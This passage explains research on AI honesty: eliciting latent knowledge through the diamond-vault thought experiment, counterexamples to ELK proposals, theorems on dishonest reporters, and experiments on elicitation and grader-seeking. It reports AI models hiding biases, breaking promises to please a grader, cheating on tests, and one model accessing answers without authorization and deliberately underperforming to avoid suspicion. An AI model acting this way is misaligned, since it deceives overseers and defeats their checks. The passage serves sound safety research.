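This is a harder test of honesty than OpenAI's, because the model lied every time before training. The training data contained none of the invented biases, yet the persona often named the one it had used. When Dietz and colleagues switched the persona on in an empty conversation, it sometimes listed several of the biases, including a habit of asking for tips when writing in German. It could not have learned those details from an outside reviewer's labels.

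However, the invented biases were more visible than Dietz and colleagues suggest, since ordinary Llama, given only the text, detected almost half of the answers that exploited them. The researchers also trained each version only once and reported results for the best of two to four review instructions. The persona sometimes described a bias correctly but then answered PASS, with the explanation that exploiting it had been legitimate.

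The adapter can be on while the persona reads the whole conversation, or only from the start of the review. Turning it on only for the review lowered the average of the two accuracies from 96.0% to 84.8% for the persona trained on ordinary Llama's answers, and to 87.3% for the other, even though this option preserves the internal activity that produced the answer and so should make self-knowledge easier to use. The best results therefore came from a persona that reread the conversation with slightly different weights.

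To estimate how much the persona relied on self-knowledge, Dietz and colleagues swapped the system prompts, pairing answers written under the neutral prompt with the prompt that encouraged a fault, and vice versa. When Gemma-3-12B was trained and tested on its own answers, the swap lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. When it was trained and tested on answers by Qwen3-14B, and so could not recall the intentions behind them, the swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. This estimate is rough because the prompts may also reveal more about one model's answers than the other's.

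The persona usually handled new kinds of misconduct well. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 93.9% on the kinds in its training and 90.6% on others. But the persona did very badly on made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the persona has nothing to confess.

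## The guarded vault: questions the labeler cannot check

A judge who scores a confession can check a fault once the model has pointed it out. But for some questions, the labelers cannot find out the answer, even when the model could give it. Researchers call the problem of training a model to answer such questions honestly *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a thought experiment about a stolen diamond.

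### Two reporters with the same score

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions with the best-looking video. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that stops a thief could look the same on video as one that ends with the diamond stolen and a screen in front of the camera showing it still in place.

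To predict the second video correctly, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Nobody can reliably label the complicated cases, so the developers train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. They hope it will then answer honestly in the complicated cases too.

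At least two kinds of reporter would perform perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points occupied by the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* infers what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions. If a thief hides the theft behind a screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

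The human simulator is a case of evaluator simulation in which the evaluator is a person. Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't. If the labels are perfect, both reporters have the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

### Giving the labeler more information

Privileged information seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes the labels. The camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the viewer now gets the answer wrong, and the operator's label shows the error.

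But a reporter could simulate a more thorough viewer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would match the operator's labels and fail only if the AI later used a flaw that no person understands, such as an obscure effect in the transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. AI assistants could teach the labelers about such effects, but the reporter could then simulate the better-taught labelers. Christiano and colleagues argue that some gap may always remain, because explaining everything a network has learned could take far more computation than training it did.

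Extra sensors have a similar limit. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers sensors whose readings the labelers see but the predictor never trains on. A capable predictor could guess where the developers put them and what they would show. The human simulator can then work out what a labeler would conclude from all the readings, which may take little more computation than it would without the extra sensors.

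The labelers could also ask another AI to design an experiment that exposes any tampering. However, the experiment might tamper with the sensors and produce suspicious evidence in a safe vault. The labelers could instead measure the fewest steps needed to produce such evidence, hoping that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it. The Alignment Research Center imagines a case where 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing it takes only 10. After 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200, while faking evidence in an untouched vault takes little more than 100, so the vault with the most tampering would look the safest.

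### One hundred hidden thefts

Suppose 100 thefts leave no trace on camera and the predictor represents all of them, so its own probability of theft is 1 each time. An extra check, such as weighing the pedestal, catches 60. The labeler then marks those 60 "stolen" and the other 40 "safe".

If the reporter can't tell which thefts the check will catch, "stolen" is its best single answer every time, and this answer is honest. But if it states a probability under a proper scoring rule, training pushes it towards 0.6, although the predictor's own probability is 1. If it can tell which thefts the check will catch, it does best by answering "safe" for the other 40. The table also shows what happens if the check catches only 40:

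| Thefts caught | Can the reporter tell which? | Best-scoring answers | Labels they match | Labels matched by always saying "stolen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | "Stolen" for all 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | Yes | "Stolen" for 60, "safe" for 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 40 | No | "Safe" for all 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | Yes | "Stolen" for 40, "safe" for 60 | 100 | 40 |

A better check narrows the difference between the two reporters. If it caught 99 of 100 thefts, honest answers would match 99 labels. But a reporter that recognized the remaining theft could match all 100 by hiding it.

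A check is especially useful when the reporter can't predict which thefts it will catch. If it catches more than half of the thefts that look alike to the reporter, the honest answer scores best for all of them, including those the check misses. Developers could choose at random which thefts to inspect. If they also know how often the check misses a theft, Liu, Wang and Chen's correction for noisy labels would raise the stated probability that scores best from 0.6 back to 1. The correction would not help with thefts that the reporter can tell the check will miss.

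### Which reporter is easier to learn?

When two reporters score equally well, training may favour whichever is simpler or quicker to run. Developers can try to influence this with a *regularizer*, a penalty on some feature of the network other than its errors.

A penalty on complexity may favor the human simulator over the direct translator once the predictor is large enough. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so it may start out simpler than the human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. But those definitions can get longer as the predictor grows, while the size of the human simulator depends on people and stays fixed. Counting the people in a room is fairly easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but the definition of a person gets more complicated if it represents molecules, and more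 complicated still with atoms or fields.

A penalty on computing time has the same weakness, although Christiano and colleagues think it is more promising. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to understand the scene, and the direct translator can reuse it. They therefore leave open the possibility that answering honestly would be the fastest method if the training questions were hard enough.

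### Hiding the labeler's beliefs from the reporter

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for better ideas. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each proposal to survive every known counterexample, including cases where direct translation is far more complex and slower than human simulation. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A prize meant that it took a new counterexample to defeat the proposal, not that the proposal solved the problem.

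Several proposals kept information from the reporter instead of giving more to the labeler. The human simulator needs to know what the video will show, because the labeler's beliefs depend on it. The direct translator can use earlier steps in the predictor's calculations, such as the thief picking up the diamond. Perhaps developers could hide the information that reveals the labeler's beliefs and leave the reporter enough to work out the truth.

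One way is to let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read and penalize it for each part it reads. This can fail if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter penalized for every further step can reduce its penalty by stopping there and answering "safe".

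Alternatively, developers could choose in advance a small, fixed part of the predictor for each question. This fails if the predictor doesn't store its facts in fixed places. For example, it might store them as a list of sentences whose order depends on what it detected first. Then the direct translator can't find the information about the diamond either.

A third group of proposals involves showing random parts of the predictor to many reporters, so that some might get enough information to translate but too little to simulate. But if simulation needs much less information than translation, almost every part that is enough for translation may also be enough for simulation.

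The most sophisticated version trains another network to compress the predictor's state into a summary that is enough to answer many questions but doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct the video. The counterexample is a compressor that itself works out what a person would believe and encodes only those beliefs. Its summary reveals nothing about the video beyond what follows from the answers, but it contains all the labeler's mistakes. It can be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out every fact that has no meaning in human terms.

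The Alignment Research Center is less confident about this last counterexample. The simplest version has to list every possible state of the world, and a computationally feasible shortcut may not exist. The center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate some things and simulate others. Such a reporter would be more honest than a pure simulator, but developers would not know which answers to trust.

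Some entrants suggested randomly hiding parts of the input, such as a clue that would let a labeler discover the theft. The simulator would then have to predict whether the labeler saw the clue. But it can assume the labeler was confident enough to write a label, and give the most likely answer in that case. Hiding inputs makes simulation harder, but simulation can still take much less computation than translation.

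Other prizewinners tried to make the truth useful. One idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI reconstruct the predictor's internal state, since true answers should reveal more about that state than a person's mistaken beliefs would. But the reporter could use answers that nobody can check as a secret code. For instance, it could describe events on the far side of the moon in whatever way tells the second AI the most.

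These counterexamples all describe possible situations. They disprove any claim that a method always works, but they don't show how often it would fail.

### Three theorems about honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalized the problem and proved theorems about it. One theorem shows that honest and truthful answers are the same under two conditions. The model's observations must determine the answer, and the model must be capable enough to get nearly the highest possible reward under every change in its environment. For example, if a wind gauge jams at zero, a weather model must stop relying on it and estimate the wind from other measurements.

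The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that such a capable model must have learned a nearly accurate picture of causes and effects. When the model's probability for the true answer is off by less than one half, that answer has more than half the probability and is therefore its best guess.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best behaviour depends on the circumstances and the model's answers affect nothing except its reward. This excludes a shopping assistant whose customers act on its advice. The developers and the model must also divide the world into the same variables, so the theorem does not cover the mismatch between human concepts and the predictor's that makes translation demanding in the vault.

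A labeler makes a *learnable mistake* when, given what the model observes, the most likely label differs from the most likely truth. By another theorem, if this happens in training, every model that gets the highest possible training reward is dishonest. In the table of thefts, only the first row has no learnable mistakes. In the third row, the model can't tell which thefts the check will miss, but "safe" is still the more likely label, so the mistake is learnable.

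The last theorem covers cases like the engineer who is always right about ordinary code but misses subtle failures. Every label in training is correct, but the labeler would make mistakes in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any one model among those that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluator simulator.

The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the training method being "indifferent" between networks that fit the data equally well. Real training methods favour some of these networks over others, and the theorem would not apply to a method that favoured honest ones. But nobody has shown that ordinary training favours honest networks. The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome.

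Proper scoring rules don't remove the problem. As Friedl and colleagues point out, an auction can make people bid honestly because the winner actually receives the object. A scoring rule also gives a forecaster a reason to be honest, as long as someone rewards each forecast. After training, nobody scores the model's answers, so it must have learned a habit of honesty that lasts without the reward.

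### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can test the results of training with questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training. Friedl and colleagues cite two early examples. In 2023, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues published a benchmark for detecting falsified measurements, and in 2024, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied "quirky" models, which were trained to answer wrongly in some contexts.

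*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models. One method trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe then had to judge material such as solutions to school mathematics problems. Other methods used no correct answers and looked for internal patterns that separate a statement from its opposite.

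Distracting features often misled these methods. The researchers gave them pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to one at random. When the feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In a test on political statements, the prompt asked which were factually correct, but the predictions of every kind of method except one matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

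The researchers also used the methods to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with a score on which guessing gets 0.5. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of these commands scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Training on easy questions can transfer to a very different task, but not reliably.

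Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. All the methods should have been less confident about the opinions, but they were about as confident as they were about the mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that one method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

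These experiments provide only a little evidence about the choice between the two reporters in the vault, because the researchers read or prompted existing models and did not fine-tune any model to report. Where the methods failed, they mostly seem to have followed whatever feature was most prominent in the model, which is neither direct translation nor a simulation of the labeler. This is another way to fail, and developers might not notice it without correct answers to test against.

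### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to evaluator simulation. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's output. A model that tries to get a high score from its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, the researchers had to make models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

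Stating the difference in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognize a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then worked on a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from an earlier and a later stage of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

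| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary test could have made it look trustworthy.

As training continued, the models also sided more with the grader on style across 14 coding tests, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Their behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to any instruction in the documents. However, the trend varied between tests and comes from a single run.

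Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These experiments measured actions and did not test whether the models answer factual questions by predicting a labeler's verdict. But evaluator simulation requires a model to represent what its evaluator wants and act on it, and the later o3 model did both. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to privileged information, a task's correct answers, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

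### How much does a possible failure matter?

Worst-case arguments may be weak evidence of what trained models usually learn. The Alignment Research Center partly agrees, since it claims only that its counterexamples are possible. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, because the predictor already has the understanding needed to answer honestly.

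They study the worst case anyway for two main reasons. First, researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Second, a method that works on today's models may fail soon after AI systems surpass people in important areas, with little warning and little time to find another. Both are good reasons to do the research, but neither makes the human simulator more likely.

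The reply is strongest against the theorem about perfect labels, which leaves the outcome open. It is much weaker against the theorem about learnable mistakes, because such mistakes can occur without an unusual predictor or an ingenious thief. Expert pathologists disagree in systematic ways, and raters with only a few minutes approve convincing wrong answers. When these errors are predictable, the reward itself favours simulation. Real training may not reach the highest reward, so a rare mistake may do no harm, but a common one probably will. Højmark and colleagues' results also come from an actual training run.

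If they had to act immediately, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different regularizers and different labelers, and treat a report of tampering from any one reporter as an alarm. A reporter that fails will most likely say what a person would believe, so even a single warning deserves attention. The approach needs only one honest reporter, but it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other.

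Developers could also save some privileged information for testing. Suppose they train a reporter on labels based on the camera and never use readings from the pedestal's scale. If the reporter reports "stolen" when the camera shows the diamond but the scale shows that it is gone, it can't simply be simulating labelers who saw only the camera. The test is informative only if the reporter has not learned to expect such checks, and it can't cover thefts that also fool the scale.
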